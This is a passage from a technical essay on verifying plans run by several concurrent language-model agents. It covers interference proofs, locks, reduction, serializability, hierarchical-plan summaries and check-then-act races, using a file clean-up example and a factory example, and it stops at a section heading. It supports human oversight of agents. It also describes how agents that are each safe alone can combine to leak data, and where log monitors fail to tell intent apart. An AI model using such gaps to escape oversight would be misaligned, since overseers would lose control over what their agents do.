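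The test takes much less work than going through the interleavings. For two agents with ten atomic steps each, each proof has eleven assertions to check against the other agent's ten steps, for a total of 220 checks. Three such agents need only 660. Owicki and Gries also warn that testing rarely finds all such errors, because the interactions that reveal them may not occur during the tests. A trial run of an agent's plan can miss errors for the same reason.

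The checks are reliable only if the steps listed as atomic really are atomic. If a tool's "move file" call really copies the file and then deletes the original, a proof that treats the call as one step doesn't cover the moment when both copies exist. Some proofs also need *auxiliary variables*, which record how far each process has got but don't affect what the program does. Finding them takes ingenuity, but software can now do some of this work. *The Ghosts of Empires* (2025) presents a method that computes Owicki-Gries proofs, including the auxiliary variables, from proofs based on interleavings.

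### Rely and guarantee conditions

The Owicki-Gries test requires the steps and proofs of every process. An overseer of language-model agents rarely has these in advance, since the agents choose many of their steps during the run. In 1983, Jones objected in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* that the test comes too late even for ordinary programmers, who run it after finishing the components and may then discover that they built everything on a false assumption.

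Jones's solution was to put the assumptions into each component's specification. A *rely condition* describes the changes by others that a component can tolerate. A *guarantee condition* describes the changes that the component itself may make. Both compare two states, one earlier and one later, so they can express rules such as "this number never goes up". Two components can run together if each one's guarantee implies the other's rely condition:

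guarantee(A) implies rely(B), and guarantee(B) implies rely(A).

One of Jones's examples is a parallel search for the first entry in a list that passes some test. Several tasks search different parts of the list, and a shared variable *t* holds the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on its part of the list staying the same and on *t* never rising. Each guarantees that it will change *t* only by lowering it to the position of an entry that passes the test. The guarantees imply the rely conditions, so different programmers could write the tasks without seeing each other's code.

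For the clean-up agents, let *c1′* and *c2′* describe the storage after a change. Between its two calls, A relies on copy 2 staying in place if it is there:

*c2* implies *c2′*.

B's instructions suggest this guarantee, that it will leave copy 1 alone and will not remove the last copy:

*c1′* = *c1*, and (*c1* or *c2*) implies (*c1′* or *c2′*).

Suppose both copies exist and B deletes copy 2. This satisfies B's guarantee, since copy 1 is untouched, but it breaks A's reliance on copy 2. The same conflict occurs in the other direction. B can't strengthen its guarantee to rule out deleting copy 2, because deleting copy 2 is its whole task. An overseer who wrote down these conditions would find the conflict before either agent made a call.

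Jones also says that a component whose specification includes no such conditions should be assumed to rely on other components leaving the shared data unchanged, and to guarantee nothing itself. Two components with these defaults are incompatible if both can write to the shared data. A subagent that receives only a task description is much like a component with these defaults.

Compatibility can also be lost when a plan is refined. In the atomic version of the clean-up plan, A doesn't rely on copy 2 in particular. It tolerates any change that leaves at least one copy, and B guarantees that. A relies on copy 2 only once its step is split into two calls. So an overseer could correctly find the plan's conditions compatible, and they could still conflict once the agents work out the details.

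Jones met the same difficulty in a second version of the list search. It replaces *t* with two variables, one for the task that searches the even positions and one for the task that searches the odd positions. The smaller of the two serves as *t*. Each task now relies on no other task changing its variable. The old rule that *t* never rises does not ensure this, because a task could lower the other's variable without raising the smaller of the two. Jones had to repeat the compatibility proof for the new variables, although this was easy. For agents, this suggests repeating the interference check whenever a refinement introduces a new assumption about shared state.

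Jones's paper did not handle *deadlock*, in which processes wait for each other forever. The rely conditions must also cover everything outside the plan. The storage service's expiry rule comes with no guarantee, so the overseer would have to get one from whoever runs the service.

### A lock or an atomic deletion

One way to repair the clean-up plan is to add a lock that only one agent can hold at a time. Each agent acquires the lock before its check and releases it after its deletion. A's middle assertion now includes "A holds the lock", and the assertion before B's deletion includes "B holds the lock". These cannot both be true at once, so B's deletion can no longer falsify A's assertion. In Jones's terms, A relies on copy 2 only while A holds the lock, and B guarantees that it will delete only while B holds it.

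The lock has to cover the right data. If each agent locks only the copy it plans to delete, A locks copy 1, B locks copy 2, and neither has to wait. If each agent locks its own copy and then the other one, each may get its first lock and wait forever for the second. In 1976, Eswaran, Gray and colleagues argued in *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System* that a database user needs to lock a logical set of data instead of a physical one. Here that set would be "all copies of this dataset". They also showed that nobody may request a new lock after releasing one. An agent that locks copy 2, checks it, unlocks it, and then locks copy 1 for deletion breaks this rule, and the company can lose its data again.

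The other repair is the conditional deletion described earlier, which the storage service performs as one atomic step. Owicki and Gries write such steps as "await *B* then *S*", which waits until *B* is true and then performs *S* before any other process can make *B* false. The clean-up agents have no reason to wait, so A's step becomes

await true then (if *c2* then *c1* := false).

The middle assertion disappears from both proofs. Every remaining assertion is "at least one copy exists", and neither agent's step can make that false.

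The atomic call is probably the better choice when the service offers it, because it avoids the problems that locks cause when an agent is slow. An agent that uses a lock holds it while the language model generates its next action, and if the agent stalls, the others have to wait. A time limit on the lock prevents this but creates another stale premise, because a slow agent may delete a copy after its lock has expired.

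A lock is more useful when the check requires judgement. A storage service can test whether copy 2 exists, but an agent might want to open it and see whether the data is usable. The agent could do this without a lock if the service can then delete copy 1 on the condition that copy 2's version number hasn't changed since the inspection.

Each repair works only if every deletion uses it. The expiry rule does not check a lock that the agents use by convention, and an ordinary delete command skips the test in the atomic call. The service's administrator could prevent the second problem by disabling ordinary deletions for that dataset, including those made by the expiry rule.

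### Lipton's reduction

Locks make proofs harder to read. *Mover Logic* (2024) gives the example of a shared counter whose value should be even whenever its lock is free. The counter's specification has to include this rule, even though it matters only to the code that uses the counter, and that code's specification has to mention the counter's lock. Proofs would be simpler if everything done while holding the lock counted as one step.

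Richard Lipton's *Reduction* (1975) gives conditions under which a proof may treat a sequence of steps this way. The conditions depend on which steps can be swapped. A step is a *right mover* if it can always be swapped with another process's step directly after it without changing the result. A *left mover* can be swapped in the same way with another process's step directly before it.

Acquiring a lock is a right mover. If A acquires the lock and B then does something, B's action cannot have involved that lock, so B could have acted first. Releasing a lock is a left mover for a similar reason. *Pretending Atomicity* (Lamport and Schneider, 1989) describes Lipton's theorem as allowing a sequence to count as one step if it consists of right movers, then one step of any kind, then left movers. In any run, one can shift the right movers later and the left movers earlier until no other process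 acts between the steps of the sequence. The result is the same as if the whole sequence had happened at once.

Without a lock, the clean-up agents fail this condition. A's check is not a right mover, because if B deletes copy 2 just after the check, swapping the two steps changes what A finds. A's deletion is not a left mover, because moving it ahead of B's check changes what B finds. The sequence therefore contains two steps that cannot move, and the theorem allows only one.

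With the lock, A makes four calls: acquire, check, delete, release. No other agent can touch either copy while A holds the lock, so the check and the deletion can each move left or right. The acquire can move right and the release can move left, so the four calls count as one atomic step, and the reviewer's original proof applies to them.

The single unrestricted step in the middle corresponds to what database engineers call the *commit*, according to *Dynamic Reductions for Model Checking Concurrent Software* (2016). The commit is when an action's effects become permanent or visible to others. An agent could satisfy Lipton's condition by preparing its work in a private folder, publishing it in one atomic call, and then deleting its temporary files. The preparation can't include an ordinary read of shared data that others might change, because that read is not a right mover.

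Reads that the agent confirms at the end are an exception. *Proving Linearizability Using Reduction* (2018) considers a write that succeeds only if a variable still has the value that the process read earlier. If the write succeeds, the earlier read counts as a right mover. The conditional deletion with a version number relies on the same reasoning. Even if the agent spends ten minutes inspecting copy 2, a successful deletion shows that the copy did not change in the meantime.

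Lipton's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the Complexity of Checking Soundness of Natural Reductions (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example of two steps that a proof can safely treat as one even though they don't meet the condition. A sequence that fails the condition therefore needs further checking, which the table of interleavings provides for the clean-up agents.

A further limit concerns what happens partway through the sequence. Lamport and Schneider compare a single atomic step with two separate ones that do the same work:

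*y* := *x* + 1; *x* := *y*

If *x* and *y* start out equal, they are equal before and after the atomic version runs, but in the split version they differ after the first assignment. A rule that *x* always equals *y* therefore holds only for the atomic version, even though both steps are movers because no other process is involved. In general, reduction ensures that a property holds whenever no process is partway through its sequence.

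Lamport and Schneider prove that the property also holds partway through if the steps before the middle step never break the property, the steps after it never repair a violation, and those later steps can always finish. The locked clean-up meets these conditions because only the deletion changes the storage. At least one copy therefore exists throughout the run.

### Serializability and intermediate states

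Reduction is a way to prove that one sequence of steps behaves like a single step. Databases are designed to achieve a similar result for all their users' transactions at once. A parallel run of several transactions is *serializable* if it has the same outcome as running them one after another in some order. Linearizability does not give this guarantee for groups of calls.

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, summarise the classic argument for why this protects an invariant *I*. Suppose that whenever a transaction runs alone from a state where *I* is true, *I* is still true when it finishes.

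1. *I* is true at the start of the run.
2. In the equivalent serial order, the first transaction leaves *I* true, so the second starts with *I* true and also leaves it true, and so on to the last.
3. The parallel run has the same outcome as the serial one, so *I* is true at the end.

The overseer can therefore check each participant separately and leave the interleavings to the database. None of the four bad orders in the clean-up example is serializable. In each, A found copy 2 before B deleted it, so A would have to come first in any equivalent serial order, but B also found copy 1 before A deleted it, so B would have to come first too.

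An agent's plan can fail the requirement that each step be safe in any state where *I* is true. Suppose a lead agent checks that both copies exist while planning, then tells one subagent to delete copy 1 and another to delete copy 2, with no further checks. Each deletion is safe in the state the lead agent saw, but deleting copy 1 is unsafe if only copy 1 exists, so the argument's first assumption is false. The data would be lost even if the subagents ran one after another. The check must be part of the same transaction as the deletion, even if a different agent performs the check.

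The argument covers the end of the run but not every state along the way. Suppose only one copy is left, and an agent renames it by deleting the old file and then uploading the same data under a new name. The agent starts and finishes with one copy, so it preserves the invariant when it runs alone. But the storage is empty between the deletion and the upload, and if the agent crashes then, the copy may be permanently lost.

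Databases usually hide unfinished changes from other users and undo them after a crash, but ordinary file storage often does neither. An overseer who needs the invariant to hold at every moment has to check each atomic step, as in the Owicki-Gries test. In this case, the simple remedy is to upload the new file before deleting the old one.

### Invariants that need no coordination

Serializability usually requires transactions that touch the same data to wait for each other. If each transaction takes *d* seconds, at most 1/*d* can finish per second, as Bailis and colleagues point out. If agents need a minute each, at most 60 can finish per hour. In a test on eight database servers, transactions that each wrote a single item ran at over 12 million per second without coordination and about 1.1 million with locks. So it is useful to know which invariants would still hold if transactions didn't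 wait.

Bailis and colleagues answer this with *invariant confluence*. In their model, each transaction works on its own snapshot of the data, and the system merges the results later. The transactions are invariant confluent if the invariant is always true after merging two states that were reached from a common starting point through such transactions and merges, with the invariant true at each stage.

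The two-copies example fails this condition. Starting with both copies, A deletes copy 1 in its snapshot and B deletes copy 2 in its own. Each snapshot still has one copy and satisfies the invariant, but a merge that applies both deletions leaves none. The merge has to keep a record of deletions, because simply pooling the files in the two snapshots would bring both copies back. Bailis and colleagues use an almost identical case, in which a payroll database must always contain at least one user and two transactions each remove a different one.

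By contrast, the rule "every stored copy is encrypted" still holds after the merge if each agent refuses any change that would leave an unencrypted copy in its own snapshot. Every copy in the merged state comes from one of the two snapshots, and both contain only encrypted copies. The same proof works for any rule that applies to each record separately. A rule about the number of records, such as "at least one copy remains", can fail after the merge even if every snapshot satisfies it.

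Bailis and colleagues prove that invariant confluence is necessary and sufficient for running without coordination, if the system must accept every transaction valid in its own snapshot and eventually merge all the data. So better reasoning would not help the clean-up agents as long as each decides from its own snapshot and deletes its copy whenever that snapshot permits. Either the agents have to communicate or someone has to change their instructions.

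A small change to the instructions could be enough. The plan could name copy 2 as the one to keep and replace "at least one copy remains" with "copy 2 remains". The new invariant implies the old one but applies to a single record, so agent A can delete copy 1 at any time, and agent B must leave copy 2 alone. Bailis and colleagues use a similar idea for unique ID numbers, where each server gets its own range in advance so that it can assign numbers without coordinating with the others. This makes the plan less flexible, since someone has to revise it if copy 2 is damaged.

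How often invariants pass depends on the application. TPC-C, a standard database test based on a wholesale supplier, has twelve invariants, and ten of them are invariant confluent. The other two require order numbers to be sequential. Bailis and colleagues used coordination only when assigning order numbers, and their system processed 25 times as many new orders as the best previous result. Agents could likewise do most of their work in parallel and coordinate only for the few actions that need it.

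The analysis protects only the invariants that someone has written down. For an application with incomplete rules, Bailis and colleagues recommend a more cautious method such as serializability. Agents often work under incomplete rules, which is a reason to be careful with the analysis.

### When two agents combine their abilities

Safe parts can also form an unsafe whole when agents combine their capabilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. In the paper, a capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database or sending an email. Rules describe which capabilities make others available, and a rule may require several at once.

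The proof uses three capabilities, *u1*, *u2* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that *u1* and *u2* together make *f* available. One agent has *u1* and the other has *u2*, so neither can reach *f* alone, but together they can. For example, *u1* might be access to customer records, *u2* the ability to email people outside the company, and *f* the ability to leak the records. Spera also shows that this can happen only if some rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, then for anything the team could reach, at least one member could reach it alone.

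Spera acknowledges that researchers in logic and computer security have long known the basic phenomenon, and the example is deliberately simple. The paper's main addition is a short algorithm that takes a full list of rules and finds everything a team can reach, in time proportional to the size of the list. An overseer could run it on the combined tools of all subagents before starting them. The hard part is writing a complete list, because the algorithm misses any danger that depends on an omitted rule.

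Rules with several conditions seem to be common. Spera found at least one such rule in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks in which software used several tools, taken from two public collections. Most such combinations are presumably harmless, so this figure does not measure harm.

Another theorem in the paper is wrong. Spera claims that adding a capability never gains a system more when it already has others, and bases a method for choosing new capabilities on that claim. The three-capability example refutes it. Adding *u2* to a system with no capabilities gains one capability, while adding it to a system with *u1* gains two, *u2* and *f*. The proof about combined agents does not depend on this claim.

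The theorem is of little use for questions about timing, because in Spera's model a system never loses a capability once it has it, so the order of events doesn't affect what a team can reach. Order does matter in the clean-up example, where the same two agents with the same tools are safe in two orders and unsafe in four. If the model included a rule that the two deletions together make data loss possible, it would reject the pair in every order, even with the atomic repair in place.

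Scheduling does not prevent the leak of customer records either. The first agent can save the records to a shared folder and finish, and the second can email the folder's contents an hour later. Nothing has leaked when the second agent starts, but its email causes a leak, so the agent does not preserve the invariant from every state where the invariant is true. A reviewer who tested that agent with an empty folder would miss the leak.

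## Planning research on checking an abstract plan against the ways of carrying it out

Proofs about interference, including rely-guarantee proofs, start from a description of what each component will do. An overseer reviewing a plan often lacks that much detail because the agents have not yet chosen how to carry out each step. Planning researchers have worked with such unfinished plans since the 1970s. Their systems choose the abstract steps first and the details later, so the researchers need to know when the details can invalidate an abstract decision. One group devised a test that covers every listed way of carrying out several agents' plans, including every way their actions can overlap.

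### Hierarchical task networks

In *hierarchical task network* planning, a planner breaks abstract tasks into smaller ones until only actions that an agent can execute directly remain. For each abstract task, the planner chooses a *method*, which specifies the smaller tasks and any limits on their order. For example, "archive the logs" might have one method that compresses and uploads the logs and another that copies them to a backup disk.

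A person normally writes the methods in advance, so the planner has a complete list of the ways to carry out each task. According to de Silva, Sardina and Padgham (2017), in *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans*, such planners look ahead through the list to find a complete breakdown before acting. The paper contrasts these planners with "belief-desire-intention" agents, which choose methods while they act and so respond faster to changes, but produce somewhat worse plans. Language-model agents also tend to settle the details as they go, but usually without a list of methods.

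### The downward refinement property

Planning at the abstract level saves the most effort if the planner never has to revise the abstract plan. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang called the condition that ensures this the *downward refinement property*. It holds if every abstract solution can be refined into a concrete one whenever the problem has a concrete solution.

The property fails when the abstract plan leaves out a condition that matters. For example, a plan to move parts to a machine and then build something may look fine even though the only free vehicle cannot reach the machine. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call the property a strong requirement that is not often met in practice. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) also says that planners can rarely guarantee it in real domains.

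*The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) gives conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. For other cases, *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) models the search when each abstract plan has some probability of being refinable. Abstraction speeds up the search considerably if that probability is very low or very high, but may not help in between.

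Even where the property holds, it is too weak for an overseer. It guarantees that at least one refinement works, whereas the overseer needs to know that no refinement the agents might choose does harm. The clean-up plan has refinements that work, since the agents can run one after the other, but four of its six interleavings lose the data.

### A factory with three managers

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, set out to give the stronger guarantee. Their main example is a factory with two machines, two transport vehicles and one servicing tool. Three managers have made separate plans:

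- The production manager must make part H. This takes two stages: making part G from parts A and B on either machine, then making H from G on machine 2.
- The facilities manager must service both machines, in either order. A machine is unavailable for production during its service.
- The inventory manager must move part C to the shipping dock and parts D and E to storage bins.

All three managers need the vehicles, and two of them need the machines. Each manager's plan is a tree. At some branches the manager must carry out all the subplans, and at others the manager picks exactly one, such as making G on machine 1 or on machine 2.

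Earlier methods for merging several agents' plans treated every action as atomic, so one action could only come before another, after it, or at exactly the same time. Clement and colleagues instead give each action a start and an end. Several actions by one manager can then take place during a single action by another. Each action can have three kinds of condition:

- A *precondition* must be true when the action starts.
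- An *incondition* must be true throughout the action.
- A *postcondition* is true when the action ends.

Inconditions and postconditions also describe the action's effects. For example, while a vehicle carries part A, both are unavailable, and they become available again when the action ends. A run fails if any condition is false when an action needs it, or if the actions together use more of a resource than there is. Clement and colleagues say that one action *clobbers* another's condition when it makes that condition false, which is interference in the sense used earlier.

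The guarantee depends on describing the actions correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Giving each move the incondition "the vehicle is not free" would not stop two managers from using the same vehicle, because two overlapping moves would have the same incondition and the model would show no conflict. Clement and colleagues also had to describe the change from free to not free, and to hide its exact timing from the planner. They note that a modeler could also treat the vehicle as a resource with a capacity of one.

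### Summary information

Comparing the three plans in full would mean checking every choice and every overlap. Clement and colleagues avoid this by attaching *summary information* to each abstract step. This information lists every condition that the step's possible refinements may need or change. It serves a similar purpose to rely and guarantee conditions, but a program computes it from the plans.

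Each condition in a summary has two labels. One is "must" if the condition applies however the agent carries out the step, or "may" if it depends on the agent's choices. The other gives the timing. A precondition can apply at the very start ("first"), a postcondition at the very end ("last"), and an incondition throughout ("always"). Any of them can instead be labeled "sometimes" if it applies at some other point or only part of the time.

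The program works upward from the executable actions, whose conditions people have written down:

1. It labels each action's own conditions "must", with the timing "first", "always" or "last".
2. To summarise a parent step, it collects the conditions of the immediate subplans.
3. It drops a precondition if another subplan is certain to supply it. Making H requires part G, but the larger plan doesn't need G from outside because its first stage makes G.
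4. It changes "must" to "may" if only some of the alternative subplans have the condition.
5. It changes the timing to "sometimes" if the subplan does not come first or last within the parent.

The production manager's whole plan gets these preconditions, among others:

| Precondition | Labels | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Part A is available | Must, first | Every version begins by moving part A to a machine |
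| Machine 1 is available | May, sometimes | The manager may make G on machine 2 instead |
| Machine 2 is available | May, sometimes | Every version needs it, but the program can't tell |

The label for machine 2 is too weak, since H can only be made there. The program uses only the summaries of the two stages, and according to these, making G might leave machine 2 available for making H. In fact, making G releases machine 2 only if it has used it, and it can use machine 2 only if the machine was available beforehand. The summaries do not record that these conditions occur together. Clement and colleagues accept such losses of information because computing exact labels could take as much work as solving the whole planning problem. The error is on the safe side for an overseer, because the test for safety under every refinement treats a "may" condition as one that could be needed.

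### CanAnyWay and MightSomeWay

Two tests use the summaries. Both take a set of abstract plans and any constraints on their order.

*CanAnyWay* is true if the plans succeed under every refinement and every overlap that the constraints allow. The program looks for *threats*, where one plan may clobber a condition in another's summary. If it finds none, and no plan has internal conflicts, the plans pass the test and the agents can choose their own refinements without further coordination.

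*MightSomeWay* is true if at least one combination of refinements and timing could succeed. The program returns false if one plan must undo a condition that another requires. The planner can then discard that set of plans without examining their details.

Clement and colleagues describe a Mars rover that can take three paths between two points. Depending on the path, its highest power use during the trip is between 4 and 6 watts. With 3 watts available, no path works, so MightSomeWay is false. With 4 watts, some paths work but not all, so MightSomeWay is true and CanAnyWay is false. With 6 watts, both are true.

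For *n* plans with *c* summary conditions each, either program needs on the order of *n*²*c*² operations for conditions of the kind in the factory. Clement (2002) proves in *Abstract Reasoning for Multiagent Coordination and Planning* that the program for CanAnyWay is always correct about the summaries it receives. It can still reject a harmless set of plans, because it accounts for every set of plans that would have the same summaries. The program for MightSomeWay is reliable only when it returns false. An exact answer could require searching exponentially many schedules.

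The clean-up agents show how the program for MightSomeWay can wrongly return true. Suppose each deletion requires the other copy to exist before, during and after it. Whichever agent finishes first removes the copy the other needs, so the deletions can never both succeed, and CanAnyWay is correctly false. But either agent could go first, so neither is certain to clobber the other, and the program for MightSomeWay returns true. Once the planner constrains A to go before B, A is certain to clobber B's precondition and the program returns false. The same happens with B before A.

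A planner can also resolve a conflict by *blocking* one of an agent's options. If each agent may either delete its copy or leave it alone, blocking B's deletion makes CanAnyWay true, provided copy 2 exists at the start. This amounts to changing the instructions to name copy 2 as the one to keep, as suggested earlier. The invariant "at least one copy remains" cannot be expressed directly in the model, because each condition is a single fact or its negation. An overseer therefore has to translate a safety property into conditions on particular actions, and the tests cannot detect a mistake in that translation.

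### How much the managers can overlap

The planner starts with the managers' three top-level plans and no constraints. CanAnyWay is false because the plans may conflict over machines and vehicles, and MightSomeWay is true. The planner can then require all servicing to finish before production starts, which removes the conflicts between those two plans. The inventory manager might still need a vehicle that someone else is using, so the planner also requires production to finish before the inventory manager begins, which makes CanAnyWay true.

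The managers keep most of their freedom under this solution. The production manager can still make G on either machine, and the facilities manager can service the machines in either order. But only one manager works at a time. To let them overlap, the planner has to replace some of the top-level plans with their subplans and repeat the tests on those. Clement and colleagues report the cost of three solutions:

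| Solution | Computing time to find it | Time to complete all three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Top level, one manager at a time | 1.9 seconds | 210 units |
| Intermediate level | 69 seconds | 180 units |
| More detailed level | 667 seconds | 170 units |

The most detailed solution finishes 19% sooner than the top-level one but took about 350 times as long to find. Most of the gain came from the intermediate level. The computing times would be far shorter on a modern machine, but an overseer of agents faces the same tradeoff. The overseer can approve running subagents one at a time while knowing little about what they will do, but needs to know more to approve more overlap.

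Overlap can also reduce the managers' freedom, because the planner may have to commit them to particular subplans. Approval of the overlapping schedule then covers only those subplans, so a manager who later wants a different one has to ask for approval again.

### When summaries save work

The number of possible schedules grows extremely fast as a planner goes into more detail. If every abstract task has *b* subtasks, there are *b*^*i* tasks at level *i* of the tree. Clement and colleagues estimate the number of candidate schedules at that level as

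*k*^(*b*^*i*)

for some constant *k*. If *k* were 3 and each task had two subtasks, there would be 81 candidates at level 2 and about 43 million at level 4. A planner that finds a solution at level *i* instead of the lowest level, *d*, therefore reduces the search by a factor of about *k*^(*b*^*d* − *b*^*i*).

This gain remains even though the summaries of high-level tasks can grow long, since they collect conditions from everything below. In the worst case, checking a single candidate takes the same amount of computation at every level, but there are far fewer candidates near the top. For conditions that are simply true or false, computing all the summaries takes time at most proportional to the square of the size of the tree.

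Clement and colleagues compared search strategies on 24 problems in which a planner had to route two to four vehicles along single-lane roads to evacuate people as quickly as possible. Each search was limited to 3,500 states. The best strategies that used summaries found the best possible plan for 13 problems, only one more than the best conventional strategy. Two other conventional strategies found it for three. On most problems, however, summaries reduced the number of states searched by a factor of 10 to 100.

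Another set of experiments scheduled two to five Mars rovers on 80 problems, with 180 to 1,300 tasks per schedule. The results depended on which resources the rovers shared:

- When the only shared resource was a radio channel that every movement used, the planner with summaries found solutions almost immediately. A summary could combine all of a rover's radio use into one condition.
- When the rovers instead competed for paths, few conditions combined. The planner was still faster on most problems, but it was notably slower on many of those whose solutions lay deep in the plans. It had spent time on abstract levels that contained no solution.

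Clement and colleagues conclude that summaries help if solutions exist at an abstract level, summaries get shorter at higher levels, or the available choices differ in how many conflicts they cause. If none of these conditions holds, summaries bring no benefit and can add work. In their factory example, tasks mostly use different resources, so the summaries hardly shrink, and sending a coordinator the entire plans at once usually caused less delay than sending summaries piece by piece.

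All these experiments measured how much effort it took to find a schedule. The evidence that the schedules are safe comes from the proofs, which assume that the actions are described correctly.

### Sound abstraction of action theories

Another approach is to prove once that an abstract description is faithful, then rely on it for every plan. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, do this in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. An *action theory* gives the starting facts and, for each action, its effects and the conditions under which it is possible. They relate a high-level theory to a low-level one through what they call a refinement mapping, which gives a low-level program for each high-level action and a low-level condition for each high-level fact. This mapping goes from abstract to concrete,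 the opposite direction to Abadi and Lamport's.

In their example, a company takes a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The high-level action "deliver" becomes a program that unloads the shipment and then gets a signature. The high-level fact "delivered" means the shipment has been unloaded and signed for.

The high-level theory is a *sound abstraction* if every world that fits the low-level theory has a matching world that fits the high-level theory. Two worlds match if they meet these conditions:

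- They agree on every high-level fact.
- Each high-level action is possible in one exactly when its program can run to completion in the other.
- After any such action and its program, the two worlds still match.

If the high-level theory guarantees that a sequence of actions can be carried out and reaches a goal, then some low-level version of the sequence can also be carried out and reaches that goal. Banihashemi and colleagues also prove the stronger result that if one completed version makes a high-level fact true, every completed version does. An agent can therefore refine the actions one by one without having to undo an earlier choice, and an overseer can predict the high-level result without knowing which roads the driver will take.

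A high-level theory may still allow plans that cannot work. In the example, it doesn't specify whether the shipment has priority, so it doesn't rule out a route that priority shipments are barred from using. The low-level theory specifies that this is an express shipment, which rules the route out. Soundness covers only what the high-level theory guarantees, so a plan that the theory merely fails to rule out needs a further check.

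Banihashemi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for soundness. The translated starting facts must follow from the low-level theory, and each program must be able to run exactly when the high-level theory allows the corresponding action and must have exactly the effects stated for that action. They report that Luo has automated a related check for whether a finite system has a sound and complete abstraction, with reasonable running times on medium-sized problems. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) uses the same definition of soundness for abstractions made with the help of language models. Someone would still have to verify the soundness conditions for each abstraction a model proposed.

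The mapping could also help an overseer interpret logs. If no two high-level actions can produce the same low-level steps, and a few other conditions hold, a monitor can work out which high-level actions a log represents. But if copying a folder to an outside server could be part of either "back up the data" or "share the data", the monitor couldn't tell from the copy alone which one the agent was carrying out.

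These guarantees have two limits that matter for parallel agents. They cover only the state after each high-level action has finished, not a shipment that is unloaded but not yet signed for, or a program that gets stuck halfway. They also require each program to finish before the next one starts. In related work on supervising agents, Banihashemi and colleagues allow concurrency between high-level actions but forbid their low-level steps from interleaving. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, excludes interleaving from a similar framework because a program could pause one high-level action and continue another, possibly with different effects, which is how the clean-up agents fail.

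### Abstract robot plans with timing constraints

Hofmann also studied how a plan's hidden details can affect earlier steps. A factory robot needs its camera to pick up a workpiece. The camera takes time to start, but it can interfere with a machine's light barrier, so it should be off when the robot doesn't need it. The abstract plan includes only the moves and the grasps. If the robot's control software receives one step at a time, it starts the camera only when the order to grasp arrives, and the robot has to wait. A second robot must calibrate its arm away from obstacles, so it has to do this before driving up to a table.

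Hofmann computes one suitable refinement in advance, whereas Clement and colleagues test all of them. Hofmann's method takes an abstract plan, a model of the robot's parts with their timing, and a list of constraints. An existing verification tool then searches for a version of the plan that meets every constraint, inserting extra actions, such as turning on the camera, at the right times.

For plans of 50 actions, this took about half a second on average with only the camera modelled, 2.2 seconds with the arm's calibration as well, and 41.7 seconds with four communication units added to both. A plan of 300 actions took 53 seconds with the camera and the arm. These times would be acceptable for many agent tasks, since a language model often takes longer to carry out a plan of that length.

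The method is fast partly because the verification tool is heavily optimised, and partly because it requires the plan to be a fixed sequence and assumes that the robot controls every action. It produces one safe run, which another party's actions could still make unsafe. Hofmann also developed a method that finds a controller that satisfies the constraints whatever the environment does, but this method does not scale well. To use the faster method with several agents, an overseer would have to plan all their actions together and keep everyone else away from the shared state.

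### Agents whose refinements nobody has listed

Clement and colleagues compute summaries from a finite tree of plans. De Silva and colleagues extend the method to plans with variables, so that one summary could cover "delete file *x*" for any *x*. But they assume that no task can contain itself as a subtask, and that agents will not interleave their plans. A language-model agent with command-line access meets none of these assumptions. It can write a new program in the middle of a task, retry any number of times, and start subagents that do the same.

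CanAnyWay does not depend on the list, because it covers every set of plans with the given summaries, including plans that nobody has thought of yet. An agent could therefore invent a new way to carry out a step without invalidating the approval, provided that the new way needs and changes only what the summary allows, when the summary allows it, and achieves every effect labelled "must". This suggests writing the summary first and making the agent keep to it, instead of deriving the summary from the agent's plans.

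Permissions can enforce much of such a summary. If a subagent can use only five tools, and the overseer knows everything that each tool can change, the subagent can change only what those tools can, however it combines them. This gives the overseer a reliable list of "may" effects but no "must" effects, because permission to do something doesn't ensure that the agent will do it. MightSomeWay is then useless, since its program rejects a plan only on the basis of "must" labels. CanAnyWay still works but raises more false alarms, because there is no longer any guarantee that one agent will restore a condition that another has made false.

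The summary also has to include what each agent relies on, and permissions show this less precisely. Suppose one subagent edits the code in a repository while another writes its documentation. They change different folders, but the second subagent reads the code and may describe a function that the first is about to rename. A summary based on read permissions would show this conflict, but it would also show one for every other file the second subagent could read, and most of those conflicts probably don't matter. The overseer could shorten the list by giving the second subagent a fixed copy of the code, but the documentation might then be out of date by the time it is finished.

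When agents have broad permissions, their summaries are too vague for the overseer to approve any overlap. An agent that can run any command under a user's account may change anything the user can change, so CanAnyWay is false for almost any other agent working alongside it. The overseer can then run the agents one at a time, like the factory managers in the top-level solution, or narrow their access. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem had separate machines, so most of their actions could not affect one another, and a check could focus on the shared database.

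CanAnyWay also covers only the plans it is given. To account for the storage service's expiry rule, the overseer would have to add the rule as one more plan that may delete copy 2 at any time.

Hofmann's approach suggests fixing the refinement before the run instead, so that the agent has no choices left to make. Some researchers have tried something similar with language models by building plans from sub-plans they have already verified. This suits routine work such as archiving logs. It is much harder for a task such as finding the cause of a software fault, where the agent can't know its later steps until it sees the results of earlier ones.

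## Experiments on agents that act on outdated checks

Even when an overseer has limited what each agent may change, the facts an agent checks during the run can change before it acts on them. Security researchers call this problem *time of check to time of use*. In the two-copies example, A1 is the check and A2 is the use.

The classic case comes from file systems. A program with special privileges checks that a user may access a file, then opens the file by name. Between the check and the opening, an attacker replaces the file with a link to a different one, and the program opens a file that the user isn't allowed to access. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard remedies. The program can keep a reference to the file itself instead of its name, or the operating system can combine the check and the use in one operation, as the conditional deletion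 does.

### Why the gap is long for language-model agents

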